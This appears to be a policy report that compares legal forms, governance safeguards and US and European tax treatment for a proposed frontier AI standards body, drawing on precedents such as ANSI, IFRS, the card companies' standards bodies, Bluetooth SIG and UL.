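A company needs to add fewer members to win a majority in a small association than in a large one. Suppose an association has 20 members with one vote each and charges each member $50,000 a year. An outside company that gets 21 affiliates admitted will control 21 of the 41 votes, at a cost of $1.05 million a year.

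A veto would cost less, at $550,000 for 11 affiliates. The company could then block any motion that needs a two-thirds majority, because the 20 original members would be one vote short of the 21 required. To pass such a motion against all the original members, the company would need 40 affiliates, at $2 million. If five of the 20 original members already sided with the company, it would need only 11 affiliates for an ordinary majority.

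These are small sums for a frontier developer. If it spends $1 billion a year on research, $1.05 million is about 0.1% of that. The company would not lose the money entirely, since it now controls the association that receives the fees.

One defence is to count a company and its affiliates as one member. The bylaws then have to define an affiliate broadly enough to include people like Allied's independent sales agents, whose memberships Allied paid for. A waiting period helps if it is long and the association promptly tells existing members who has joined. Existing members could also vote on each application, but this would let them keep out honest competitors as well as shell companies.

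Another approach is to accept that anyone may join and take decisions on standards away from the general meeting.

### ANSI's rules against domination

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US organisations that write standards and approves their work as American National Standards. Its *Essential Requirements* set out the procedures that accredited organisations must follow. In 2026, these organisations had to confirm by a deadline that they complied with the ANSI (2025) edition or risk losing their accreditation (ANSI, 2026).

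ANSI calls the group that approves a standard a consensus body. Anyone with a direct and material interest must be able to take part without undue financial barriers, and a vote on the consensus body cannot depend on belonging to any organisation. Under this rule, the company with 21 paid-up affiliates would not automatically gain any votes on a standard. The rule also disadvantages honest members, because an association cannot reserve the vote on its standards for the companies that pay for the work.

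ANSI also requires that no company or type of interest dominate. For safety standards, no interest category should make up more than one-third of the consensus body, and for other standards, no category should have a majority. The organisation must at least consider separate categories for producers, users and people with a general interest. It may add others, such as insurers or testing laboratories, but not to get around the balance rule. Participants who represent a sponsor are normally classed by the sponsor's interests, which would have put Allied's recruits in the same category as Allied.

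ANSI's one-third limit is not strictly binding. ANSI calls it the "historical" criterion and says that a standards process "should" have balance. If a consensus body falls short and ANSI has not approved another formula, the organisation must reach out to missing groups but can continue working. ANSI requires no test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026) similarly says that no category "should" exceed one-third of a committee in the radon standards consortium AARST runs. A frontier AI body could make the limit binding by writing "shall" into its bylaws. It would also need to define who counts as a developer, since a cloud company that owns part of an AI lab might otherwise take a seat as a user.

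ANSI's example of a consensus rule, which organisations may adopt or replace, requires a majority of the consensus body to cast a vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no to approve. If a committee of 21 has seven AI developers, the most that the balance rule's one-third limit allows, the other 14 members can pass a safety standard over the developers' united opposition only if all of them vote for it. If one of the 14 abstains, the remaining 13 are less than two-thirds of the 20 voting yes or no, so the developers can block the standard. With a limit of one-quarter, the other members could outvote the developers even if some of them were absent or abstained.

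Organisations must try to resolve objections and explain in writing how they dealt with each one. They must also report unresolved objections to the whole consensus body, whose members can then change their votes. A participant harmed by a procedural failure can appeal, first within the organisation and then to ANSI, but must prove the harm. The organisation need not hear appeals about technical content, though a complaint that it did not properly consider a technical issue counts as procedural.

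These safeguards take time. An organisation announces a new project and accepts comments for 30 days. If someone claims that the project duplicates or conflicts with another American National Standard, the organisation has to arrange a discussion within the next 90 days and report on it within another 30. The draft then goes out for public review, and any interested party in a World Trade Organization member country can request at least 60 days to comment, with exceptions for safety, health or environmental problems. These periods can total 210 days, or about seven months, compared with 90 days if no one makes such a claim. Any substantive change to the draft needs a further round of comments. The committee can save some time by writing the draft during the early steps and voting during the public review.

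Seven months is tolerable for a standard on how to qualify an auditor but much too slow for a capability threshold that new models may make obsolete. NFPA's rules allowed an interim amendment that lasted only until the next edition of the code, and Carlon asked for one after its defeat. As a similar compromise, a frontier AI body could let a balanced committee adjust thresholds, with each change lapsing unless it is approved through the full procedure.

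### The Frontier Model Forum's members and board

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to an association with strict admission rules. The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* fall under three headings:

- **Capability.** A company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It also needs a review process that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
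- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum chose this definition to admit more companies than a strict "state of the art" test would. A developer can qualify without having the best model, but the threshold rises whenever a stronger model has been widely deployed for 12 months.

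These rules make packing almost impossible, since 21 shell companies could not each show that they have the resources to build or deploy a frontier model and a record of reviewing its safety. They also exclude nearly everyone who might disagree with developers as a group. The member companies fill the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. If such a board acted as the consensus body for a safety standard, producers would hold three times the share that ANSI's historical criterion allows.

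The Forum does not present itself as that kind of body. It identifies best practices and supports the development of standards. A board of developers may be adequate for that work, but it would be a poor model for SAFA, whose standards could eventually apply to companies that had no part in writing them.

At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to help guide its strategy. In 2024 it still described a global advisory board as a future plan, and by September 2026 its description of its governance no longer mentioned one. Outsiders on such a board could have criticised a lenient standard, but the member companies would have been free to ignore them unless the bylaws gave the board a vote.

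## How trustees, shareholders and host organisations control a body

A true foundation has no general meeting, so nobody can take control by filling one with supporters. Its founders write its purpose into a deed and choose the first board, which usually chooses its own successors. In a company, the shareholders elect the board. A hosted project shares control with its host organisation, which may have little interest in the standards.

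### Swiss and Dutch foundations

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up SAFA as a Swiss foundation in January 2027. They would sign a deed before a notary, give the foundation assets and state the purpose those assets must serve, such as maintaining safety standards for frontier AI. From then on they would have no claim to the assets.

The board could not vote to turn SAFA into a lobbying group. Under the Swiss Civil Code, only a public authority can change a foundation's purpose. It can normally do so only if the meaning of the original purpose has changed so much that the foundation has plainly drifted from its founders' intentions. Founders can reserve the right in the deed to request a new purpose without meeting this test. But SAFA's three founders would have to wait ten years, until January 2037, and make the request together. Because they are companies, the right would lapse after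 20 years.

A public authority also supervises the foundation. It checks that the board uses the assets for the stated purpose, and in serious cases it can remove board members. Since 2024, founders, beneficiaries, creditors and past or present board members have had an explicit right to complain to the authority if they have an interest in the foundation's proper management. A rival developer that merely disliked a standard would probably not qualify. The authority also would not judge whether a threshold for cyberattack skills was too lenient, because its job is to enforce the foundation's deed and the law.

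Dutch law leaves far more to the founders. The articles of a Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, must state its purpose and how board members are appointed and dismissed. The articles may let the board change anything in them, including the purpose, require someone else's consent to changes, or allow no changes at all. If they allow none, a court can still amend them if leaving them unchanged would have results the founders could not reasonably have wanted.

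An ordinary Dutch *stichting* has no standing supervisor. The public prosecutor can demand information if there is serious doubt that the board is obeying the law or the articles, and a court can dismiss board members at the request of the prosecutor or an interested party. The board can normally vote to dissolve the foundation, whereas in Switzerland that decision belongs to the supervisory authority.

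A Swiss foundation protects outsiders better than a Dutch one against founders who come to regret setting up a strict standards body. It also carries a risk when the technology changes quickly, because a purpose written in 2027 still has to make sense in 2037. A purpose such as "maintaining standards for large language models" might be out of date by then. A broader purpose would last longer but restrain the board less. In a Dutch foundation, outsiders' protection depends almost entirely on the amendment clause, so they should read that clause first.

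### How founders keep influence

Founders who give up ownership can still keep a good deal of control. The deed can let each founder appoint a director, or require the founders' approval for certain decisions, such as the choice of chief executive or the adoption of new bylaws. Anyone who reads the deed can at least see these rights.

Annual funding can give a founder influence that the deed does not mention. Suppose a foundation spends $30 million a year, of which three founders give $9 million each, and has $3 million in reserve. A founder that withholds its payment removes 30% of the budget, and the reserve covers only a third of the gap. The founder needs no vote to do this, and a supervisor cannot order a company to make a gift it never promised. The board knows this when it votes on a standard that the founder dislikes. A multi-year funding contract weakens the threat until it comes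 up for renewal.

### The IFRS Foundation

The IFRS Foundation tries to separate the people who write its accounting standards from the people who choose and pay them. More than 140 jurisdictions require these standards for most or all of their listed companies. Despite its name, the foundation is a Delaware non-profit corporation. Its main office is in London, and its constitution puts 22 trustees in charge.

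The trustees appoint the members of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), raise its money, approve its budget and check that it consults properly before issuing a standard. They may not take part in technical decisions, which the IASB makes. The IASB normally has 14 members, nine of whom must support a new standard. Full-time members must give up jobs that could compromise their independence. Since 2021 the trustees have also appointed a second board, which writes sustainability disclosure standards.

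The trustees choose their own successors, but a Monitoring Board of public authorities must approve each one. The Board's members include the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Japan's Financial Services Agency. The Board can refer a problem to the IASB but cannot decide how the IASB responds.

A bank would therefore struggle to weaken a draft standard on loan losses. It can lobby the trustees, but they cannot edit the draft. They could refuse to reappoint IASB members who support the draft, but they would have to wait for several terms to expire, and people would notice. To get friendlier trustees, the bank would have to persuade both the existing trustees and the Monitoring Board.

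The structure did less well under pressure from governments. In October 2008, as markets collapsed, European governments wanted banks to be able to stop valuing some assets at market prices. European law determines which accounting standards European companies use, so the European Union could have dropped part of the standard by itself. The trustees let the IASB skip public consultation, and the IASB made the change within days. Europe did not need a seat or a vote to get the change. The foundation created the Monitoring Board in early 2009.

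Layers of trustees work well against a company whose support the standards body can do without, but a frontier AI body would have few such companies. If one of three founding developers threatened to abandon a standard, the trustees would face much the same choice as in 2008, even if the constitution had carefully kept that developer out of the drafting.

### Shares, agreements and directors' duties

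Suppose three AI developers own a standards company with one vote per share. Two hold 40% of the shares each and the third holds 20%. If directors need a majority of the shares to win election, any two owners can choose the whole board. The smallest owner paid half as much as each of the others but has the same bargaining power, because it can form a majority with either of them. It can also end up with no directors if the other two combine.

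Owners often sign a shareholder agreement so that control doesn't depend only on how many shares each holds. Three owners might agree, for example, that each appoints two directors, and that nobody may issue new shares or change the procedure for adopting standards without the consent of all three. An owner with 20% of the shares then has the same veto over those decisions as the others. Such agreements are often private, so a public list of shareholdings can mislead readers about who controls the company.

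A Delaware court ruled in 2024 that the investment bank Moelis could not use an agreement to require its founder's approval for so many board decisions. Within months, the state legislature changed the law to permit such agreements. Founders of a Delaware company can therefore keep a veto over the board without holding most of the shares.

Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, even when a single shareholder appointed them. A director appointed by OpenAI, for example, could not lawfully pass the company's secrets to OpenAI. But these duties do little to protect the public. If a strict standard would drive away paying customers, a director who votes against it may be fulfilling their legal duty to the shareholders.

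The duties can be even weaker in a limited liability company. Delaware law lets the owners use the operating agreement to remove most of them, but not a basic obligation of good faith. A manager can then openly vote in the interest of the employer that sent them.

### The card companies' standards bodies

Payment-card companies own two influential standards bodies, both limited liability companies. One of them, the PCI Security Standards Council, writes the security rules for businesses that handle card data. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded it in 2006 and share equally in its governance. UnionPay, the Chinese card network, joined later and also has a seat on the executive committee, which sets policy.

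Shops, banks and payment processors can pay to become "participating organisations", which elect a board of advisers and comment on drafts. More than 200 organisations sent in over 6,000 comments while the council was preparing the 2022 edition of its main standard. The board only advises, so a retailer can persuade the executive committee that a rule is unworkable but cannot outvote the committee.

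Each card company, not the council, enforces the standard through its contracts with banks, which pass any fines on to shops. In 2016 the National Retail Federation, which represents US retailers, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the council, arguing that the card companies controlled it and that regulators should not treat its rules as an independent standard. The retailers had an interest in complaining because they bear much of the cost of compliance, but they were right that the card companies had the final say.

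EMVCo maintains the specifications for chip cards and other payment technology. Its six equal owners are the council's five founders and UnionPay. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a specification. Banks, merchants and technology companies can become "associates", who see the work early and can try to influence it but have no share of the ownership. Europay, Mastercard and Visa started EMVCo in 1999. Mastercard merged with Europay in 2002, which left two owners until others joined.

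Ownership has worked well for the card companies because a small group with similar interests can keep a worldwide technical system consistent. But shops follow the companies' standards because they need to accept cards, and the contracts for doing so require it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic owned SAFA and gave everyone else an advisory role, they would have the same control over the text of its standards, without contracts that make others follow them. Meta, for example, does not need their permission to release a model.

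### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It covers areas such as security, reliability and data protection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, develops the standard with advice from outside experts and companies. In July 2025, AIUC announced a $15 million funding round led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested.

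The outside experts, much like EMVCo's associates, can improve the standard, but AIUC decides what goes into it and AIUC's shareholders ultimately control the company. This lets AIUC revise the standard quickly, which is valuable when AI agents change every few months.

AIUC gains if more developers buy certification, which gives it a reason to set an easy standard. Insurers lose money when a certified agent fails, so AIUC also has a reason to be strict, but how strong a reason depends on how much of the loss falls on AIUC rather than on the insurers it works with. Insurance also does little about catastrophes, since no policy would cover the damage from an engineered pandemic. A new investor with different priorities could buy shares and change how the company weighs sales against strictness.

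### Appia and its host

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 as a project of the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), a non-profit in the Linux Foundation family that specialises in technical standards. Appia has no shareholders or self-perpetuating board of trustees. Its 13 initial members include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, the testing company Nemko, the AI insurer Armilla AI and industrial companies such as Siemens, but not Anthropic.

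The Appia Foundation plans to translate standards from ISO and similar bodies into criteria that an assessor can check. A developer that has shown its model meets the relevant criteria could pass the evidence to a company that builds, say, recruitment software with the model. That company would then have to show only that its own part meets the criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company among Appia's founders and describes the work as a missing layer that would let third parties check conformity. Appia claims no regulatory authority, and meeting its specifications does not amount to complying with the law.

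The Joint Development Foundation markets its structure as a "consortium in a box" for groups that want to start quickly. It owns a Delaware series LLC, and each project is one series within that company. The Linux Foundation supplies services and staff. According to the Joint Development Foundation's *FAQ*, projects cannot negotiate the wording of its legal agreements. Appia's charter should therefore closely resemble that of the Overture Maps Foundation, an open map-data project with the same host, except where the standard form offers a choice, as it does on fees.

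Under the Joint Development Foundation's *Membership Agreement* for Overture, a steering committee governs the project. Companies in the top membership class, called steering members, each appoint one representative. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the steering members that attended at least half of the committee's last four meetings. If three members meet that attendance requirement, each has a veto, and if four do, any two can block a decision.

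The steering committee admits new members and must approve a specification before it becomes final. It can expel a member or end the project by a three-quarters vote, but a member cannot vote on its own expulsion. It also considers appeals against its own decisions.

The host has narrower powers, mostly over money and legal documents:

- **Purpose.** JDF checks that the project stays within its host's non-profit purpose and policies, and otherwise leaves it alone.
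- **Money.** The Linux Foundation holds the members' fees and spends them as the steering committee directs, but keeps "final authority" over their use. It takes 9% of the first $1 million a year and 6% of the rest. If three steering members paid Overture's listed fee of $3 million each, the Linux Foundation would keep $570,000.
- **Charter.** JDF writes new versions of the standard charter, and the steering committee decides whether to adopt them.
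- **Intellectual property.** A project can hold copyrights, and neither JDF nor the Linux Foundation can change its copyright and patent terms alone.

A paying member's rights depend heavily on its class. An Overture steering member must provide 20 full-time engineers and pay $3 million a year. A general member pays $300,000 and can vote in the working groups that draft specifications, but has no seat on the steering committee. Companies in the contributor class pay $3,000, while non-profits and government bodies can join it free. Contributors can help draft specifications but cannot vote when a working group fails to reach consensus. Only steering members can stop a specification that a working group has approved.

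Appia uses the same three classes, though its fees may differ. It invites newcomers to join as general or contributing members and does not mention steering seats, so the founders may intend to keep those for themselves. The steering committee will also decide whether Appia develops its own certification schemes. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, as the Frontier Model Forum did at its launch, but has not described any powers for it.

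*Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles*, published by the French technology site Clubic, points out that Appia's founders are writing rules they will have to follow, and that they are joined by assessors and an insurer with a commercial interest in the result. It credits the host with at least ensuring that no single shareholder is in charge. This benefits the members, since none of them can sell the project or rewrite its patent terms alone. It does not help the public if the steering members all want a lenient specification, because the host has no say in technical content.

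Under Overture's charter, information that members disclose in the project is not confidential, even if they mark it as such, although they may not publish it without approval. Mapmakers can accept this, but a frontier AI developer would be unlikely to describe how its model helped to plan a biological attack without a promise of confidentiality. SAFA would therefore need separate confidentiality agreements or a different host.

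### Who holds which power

The table shows the usual position for each form, but a deed, bylaws or a shareholder agreement can change many of these entries. The last row follows Overture's version of JDF's charter.

| Form | Appoints the board | Can change the purpose | Can veto a standard | Can dissolve the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership association | Voting members | Members, often by a supermajority | A large enough minority of voters, and often the board | Members |
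| Swiss foundation | The board itself, or whoever the deed names | A public authority, on narrow grounds or at the founders' request after ten years | The board, unless the deed gives the decision to a separate panel | A public authority |
| Dutch foundation | The board itself, or whoever the articles name | The board if the articles allow it, otherwise a court in limited cases | The board, unless the articles give the decision to a separate panel | The board, unless the articles say otherwise, or a court |
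| US non-profit without voting members | The board itself, sometimes with outside approval | The board | The board, unless the bylaws give the decision to a separate panel | The board |
| Share-based company | Shareholders | Shareholders, usually together with the board | The directors, and any owner with a contractual veto | Shareholders, usually together with the board |
| JDF hosted project | Each steering member appoints one representative | Probably the steering committee, within the host's purpose | More than a quarter of active steering members | Three-quarters of active steering members |

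## How tax status depends on what the body does and for whom

Whichever of these legal forms a US body takes, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looks mainly at what it does and who benefits when deciding whether to exempt it from federal tax. Suppose SAFA is a Delaware non-profit, founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that writes standards and sells certification. It could seek exemption under section 501(c)(3) as a charity or safety tester, or under section 501(c)(6) as a business league. American courts have refused both exemptions to similar bodies.

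### Serving the public or serving an industry

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations Organized and Operated for Religious, Charitable, Scientific, Testing for Public Safety* sets two tests for a 501(c)(3) body. The body's charter must limit it to exempt purposes such as charity, science or education, and the body must pursue those purposes in practice. The regulation requires it to operate "exclusively" for them, but the IRS allows other activities if they are insubstantial. A substantial benefit to private parties disqualifies the body even if nobody takes profits from it.

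The IRS (2008) added several examples of private benefit to its rules. In one, a non-profit pays its president's company for a licence to teach the company's training programme. The non-profit fails the private-benefit test even if the fee is reasonable. SAFA could have the same problem if it built its standards around a test that one founder owned and charged for.

Under the eCFR's *Business leagues, chambers of commerce, real estate boards, and boards of trade*, a business league must improve conditions in at least one "line of business", and it may not exist to perform services for particular firms or to run a business of a kind ordinarily run for profit. The IRS generally defines a line of business as a whole industry, or all of an industry in one area. A business league can therefore openly serve AI developers, which a charity cannot, but it must serve the industry, not just its founders.

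### A safety laboratory controlled by insurers

Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), which tested products for fire and other hazards, claimed tax exemption for 1936 to 1938 both as a charitable or scientific body and as a business league. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit rejected both claims in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943).

Fire insurers controlled UL. All but two of its 15 trustees were officers of insurance companies, and its 91 associate members had no say in management. Almost all its income came from manufacturers, who paid to have their products tested. UL gave its label and some publicity to products that passed, and did not announce failures. Ordinary buyers could not order a test. UL never paid a dividend, but it made $183,339 in 1937, which suggested to the tax tribunal that it meant to earn a profit.

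The judges accepted that the public might get better products, but they considered this incidental to what the insurers and manufacturers gained. "This does not sound like charity to us," they wrote. UL also failed to qualify as a business league, because commercial laboratories did the same kind of work for profit.

The same reasoning would apply to SAFA if its founders chose the board and developers paid for the certificates. SAFA would have a better claim to serve the public if outsiders held most of the board seats, if it published failures, and if people other than developers could request a test. None of this would help it qualify as a business league, because private companies already sell AI testing and certification.

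In 1954, Congress added "testing for public safety" to the tax-exempt purposes in section 501(c)(3). The definition, as the IRS later quoted it, includes testing consumer products such as electrical goods. A chatbot is a consumer product, so a laboratory that tested whether released chatbots were safe for children might qualify.

Testing unreleased models for their developers is harder to fit into the definition. In 1968 the IRS refused exemption to a non-profit that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies. It reasoned that a drug awaiting approval was not yet a consumer product and that the tests mainly served the manufacturer. SAFA's reported plans also concern tests before release. SAFA could reasonably argue that testing whether a model helps with biological weapons protects people who will never use the model, but the founders could not be sure the IRS would agree. If SAFA only wrote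 standards and decided which auditors were qualified, it might not count as a tester.

### Serving only part of an industry

The National Muffler Dealers Association, despite its name, served only dealers with a Midas franchise. According to Quimbee's *National Muffler Dealers Association, Inc. v. United States*, it mainly bargained with Midas over franchise terms. It later changed its bylaws to admit other dealers but recruited none. In *National Muffler Dealers Assn. v. United States* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that it was not a tax-exempt business league. The IRS reads the decision as denying exemption to any body that helps one group compete with another in the same industry.

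An association can fail this test even if it serves most of the market. Guide International's members were organisations that used IBM mainframe computers. It ran three week-long conferences a year, banned sales at them and opened its research library to non-members. IBM supplied staff and copiers, and learned from the discussions what its customers wanted. In *Guide International Corporation v. United States of America* (1991), the Seventh Circuit called Guide a "powerful marketing tool for IBM". The court held that IBM's 70 to 75% of the mainframe business was only a segment of the industry. In *Rev. Rul. 74-147* (1974), the IRS ruled that a users' group open to owners of various manufacturers' computers did qualify.

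Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore not count as an industry, however much of the AI market they held together. SAFA would have to show that other developers, such as Meta and Cohere, also benefit. The muffler dealers' experience suggests that a right to join is weak evidence of this if competitors don't use it. Stronger evidence would be that competitors took part, or that they could use the standards and buy certification on the same terms as the founders.

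Tax status also depends on whether "frontier AI" is an industry or only the top segment of a larger one. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) body although it admits only frontier developers, which suggests that the IRS can accept a small group of them. But the Forum doesn't sell certification. IRS recognition also isn't permanent. Guide, a users' group, had been exempt since 1971, but a 1983 ruling on a similar group put its status in doubt.

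### Why Bluetooth's standards body had to pay tax

Bluetooth SIG is the closest precedent for a SAFA that sells certification. Ericsson, Toshiba, IBM, Intel and Nokia incorporated it in Delaware in 2000 as a non-profit to own and develop the Bluetooth wireless standard. By 2005 it had 4,148 members. Independent laboratories tested members' products and independent boards certified them. For each product, the manufacturer then paid Bluetooth SIG a listing fee to use the trademark, usually $10,000, or $5,000 if it also paid annual dues.

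The IRS refused to exempt Bluetooth SIG as a business league. It paid about $900,000 in tax and penalties for 2000 to 2002 and sued for a refund, but lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Bluetooth SIG Inc. v. USA* (2010). The judges reasoned as follows:

1. **Bluetooth SIG ran a commercial business.** Companies license trademarks and technology for profit all the time. A low price, or a licensor that treats all manufacturers alike, does not change that.
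2. **It did not serve a whole industry.** Its marketing helped members at the expense of other wireless companies. Nor could "Bluetooth products" be an industry of their own, because the members had created the product together and nobody could make it without joining.
3. **It sold services to particular firms.** Each listing fee bought one manufacturer the right to put the trademark on one product. The judges relied on the First Circuit's *Mib, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1984), which concerned a data bank that charged life insurers for each applicant they checked.
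4. **These services were a large part of its work.** Product fees supplied about 40% of its revenue in 2002. If Bluetooth SIG made a profit on certification, it differed from exempt bodies that charged only their costs. If it spent all the fees on certification, that showed how much of its effort certification took.

SAFA would have a better case on the second point. Its founders sold AI models long before they planned a standards body, and any developer can build a model without a certificate. Plywood manufacturers won a similar case in 1967, partly because their association's quality inspections benefited the whole industry and made no profit. In 1970 the IRS also exempted a manufacturers' non-profit that ran a testing programme, let certified products carry its seal, and charged fees that covered only the programme's cost.

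If certification became compulsory, as Hassabis proposed, SAFA's tax position could get worse. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the 1970 ruling partly because the non-profit in that ruling had not controlled whether its members could make or sell their product. Such control does not always prevent exemption, since FINRA controls access to the securities business and is an exempt business league.

People disagreed at the time about how far the decision reached. Michael Foley, who ran Bluetooth SIG, predicted that new industry organisations would "most likely" not get 501(c)(6) status, according to International Tax Review's *End of the line for Bluetooth SIG tax exemption*. Another commentator in the article thought the court had mostly applied settled principles. Foley's prediction now looks too broad, because MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum both have that status, but his warning still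 applies to bodies that earn much of their income by selling a mark.

### What the founders can deduct

Suppose each founder pays SAFA $20 million a year. If all three are profitable and can deduct the whole amount at the 21% federal rate, each saves $4.2 million in tax, for a total of $12.6 million. This is likely several times what SAFA itself would owe, so the founders may care more about their own deductions than about SAFA's exemption.

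A deduction for charitable gifts may be worth little to a large company. A corporation can deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income, and since 2026 it can deduct only the part of its total giving above 1% of that income. A company with $10 billion in taxable income therefore can't deduct its first $100 million in gifts, and its $20 million for SAFA would save it no tax if it gave nothing else. A company without taxable income can't use the deduction that year.

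Members can normally deduct dues to a business league as ordinary business expenses, with no such floor or ceiling. They cannot deduct the share the league spends on lobbying, including attempts to influence Congress or cabinet officers. If SAFA spent 5% of its dues that way, each founder would lose a $1 million deduction and pay $210,000 more in tax. SAFA would have to either tell members what share of their dues they cannot deduct or pay a tax on the lobbying money.

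A company can sometimes deduct a payment to a charity as a business expense too, if it expects a financial return commensurate with the payment. But the more the founders stressed SAFA's benefits to their businesses, the weaker its claim to serve the public would be.

Congress made organisations that test for public safety tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) but left them off the list of organisations that can receive deductible charitable gifts. An individual who gave $20 million to such an organisation would get no deduction, but an AI company that paid it the same amount to manage the company's own product risks might still deduct the payment as a business expense.

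### When three companies supply most of the money

US tax law treats a 501(c)(3) body as a "private foundation" unless it falls under one of several exceptions. This tax category does not depend on whether the body has members. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of private foundation* (1972), the exceptions generally cover bodies with broad public support and those that assist them. Organisations that test for public safety also fall outside the category.

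To show broad support, a charity usually has to get at least a third of its support from the public over five years. Gifts from governments and most other public charities count in full, but those from any other donor count only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If SAFA's three founders each gave $20 million a year, total support over five years would be $300 million, and only $6 million from each founder would count. Public support would be $18 million, or 6% of the total. A more lenient test, which looks at the charity's circumstances as a whole, still requires 10%.

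Another test also counts fees from exempt work. If SAFA received an additional $20 million a year in certification fees, and all of it counted as public support, the public share would be $20 million out of $80 million, or 25%. To pass the usual test instead, SAFA would need about $23 million a year from governments, public charities or many smaller donors.

As a private foundation, SAFA would face strict rules on dealings with its main donors. For example, it could accept free computing from Google, but paying Google for computing, even at a fair price, would generally trigger penalty taxes. This would be a serious problem if SAFA tested frontier models, because Google is one of the few companies that can supply enough computing for such tests. Business leagues do not have to pass a public support test.

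### A worked budget

Suppose SAFA receives $60 million in contributions and $20 million in certification fees in a year. It spends $65 million, including $12 million on certification. Its $15 million surplus consists of $8 million from certification and $7 million from everything else.

An exempt body still pays tax on profit from a business that is not substantially related to its exempt purpose. Needing the money does not make the business related. In *Louisiana Credit Union League v. United States* (1980), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, the IRS had taxed an exempt league's income from insurance endorsements, debt collection and data processing. SAFA could argue that certification is different because it puts the standards into practice.

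| SAFA's position | Taxable profit | Federal tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt, with certification as part of its purpose | None | None |
| Exempt, with certification as an unrelated business | $8 million | $1.68 million |
| Not exempt | $15 million | $3.15 million |

Certification brings in 25% of SAFA's revenue in this example. The Ninth Circuit cited earlier cases in which services that produced about 30% and almost 60% of an association's revenue were too large to be incidental. SAFA would be just below that range, but no fixed percentage would guarantee its exemption. It could reduce the risk by cutting its fees to $12 million, which would eliminate the profit from certification. Or it could move certification into a taxable subsidiary, as UL did with its commercial testing in 2012.

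The $3.15 million figure assumes that all the contributions are taxable income and that SAFA can deduct all its costs in the same year. It does not account for state taxes or losses from earlier years. If the founders' payments were true gifts, they might not count as income, which would lower the tax.

Several limits on deductions could push the figure up:

- **Lobbying.** SAFA could not deduct these costs. If $3 million of its spending went on lobbying, it would owe another $630,000.
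- **Research abroad.** A taxable body has to spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years. If SAFA spent $10 million on research in London, it could deduct only about $330,000 in the first year. Its tax that year would rise by about $2 million, to $5.2 million, though it could deduct the rest later.
- **Services to members.** A taxable membership body cannot use a loss on serving members to reduce its profit from outsiders. This makes no difference here, because both sides of the budget show a surplus. But if contributions fell to $50 million and only outsiders bought certificates, SAFA would owe $1.68 million on its certification profit, although its whole surplus would be only $5 million.

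Exemption also has a cost for a body that hires AI researchers. Exempt organisations pay a 21% tax on any employee's annual pay above $1 million, and since 2026 this has applied to all staff instead of mainly the five best paid. If SAFA paid 14 people $1.5 million each, it would owe $1.47 million, which is exactly the difference between the two tax bills in the table.

### Switzerland, Belgium and the United Kingdom

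The same budget would produce quite different tax bills in Europe, depending mostly on how each country treats certification.

**Switzerland** exempts bodies that irrevocably devote their profits to a public purpose, but this exemption is hard to get for a body that serves its members' business interests. Even without it, a Swiss association pays no profit tax on its members' dues. If SAFA's contributions counted as dues, it would pay profit tax only on its certification profit. The federal tax, at 4.25%, would be about $340,000, and SAFA would also owe cantonal and local tax.

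In **Belgium**, many non-profits are not subject to corporation tax if they do little or no commercial activity, and there is a special rule for associations that advance their members' professional interests. If SAFA's certification business made it subject to the tax, it would owe 25% of its whole surplus, or $3.75 million, which is more than it would owe in the United States.

In the **United Kingdom**, a charity pays no tax on profit from trade that directly carries out its charitable purpose. It can run other businesses through a subsidiary, which usually owes no tax if it donates its profits to the charity. A trade body that is not a charity generally owes no tax on a surplus from its own members, but it owes tax on profit from non-members. At a 25% tax rate, SAFA would owe $2 million on its profit from certification sold to non-members.

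### Whether tax should decide the legal form

In the American example, if certification is taxable anyway, losing exemption would cost SAFA another $1.47 million a year, which is about 2% of its costs, or $490,000 per founder. The full tax bill of $3.15 million is less than 5% of costs, and SAFA could reduce it by keeping a smaller surplus. The founders' deductions are worth more than this tax, but a business payment can be deductible whether or not the recipient is exempt.

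These sums are too small to justify a legal form that gives the wrong people control of the standards. The founders should first decide who will control SAFA and then seek a tax status that fits, even if that means paying some tax. A refusal from the IRS could still hurt SAFA's reputation, because critics could cite it as an official finding that SAFA mainly served its founders or paying customers.

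## How a standards body can be bought, converted or emptied

A US tax exemption stops a standards body from paying its profits to private owners, but it doesn't prevent a takeover. A newcomer can pack an association with friendly members, as the steel companies did at NFPA, or use one of the methods below.

| Route | What the newcomer gets | Forms it affects | Who normally has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
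| Sale of shares | The votes that elect the board | Share-based companies | The shareholders who sell |
| Replacement of the sole member | The power to appoint the board | Non-profits with a parent organisation | The parent |
| Sale of assets | Copyrights, trademarks and contracts | All | The board, often with members or shareholders |
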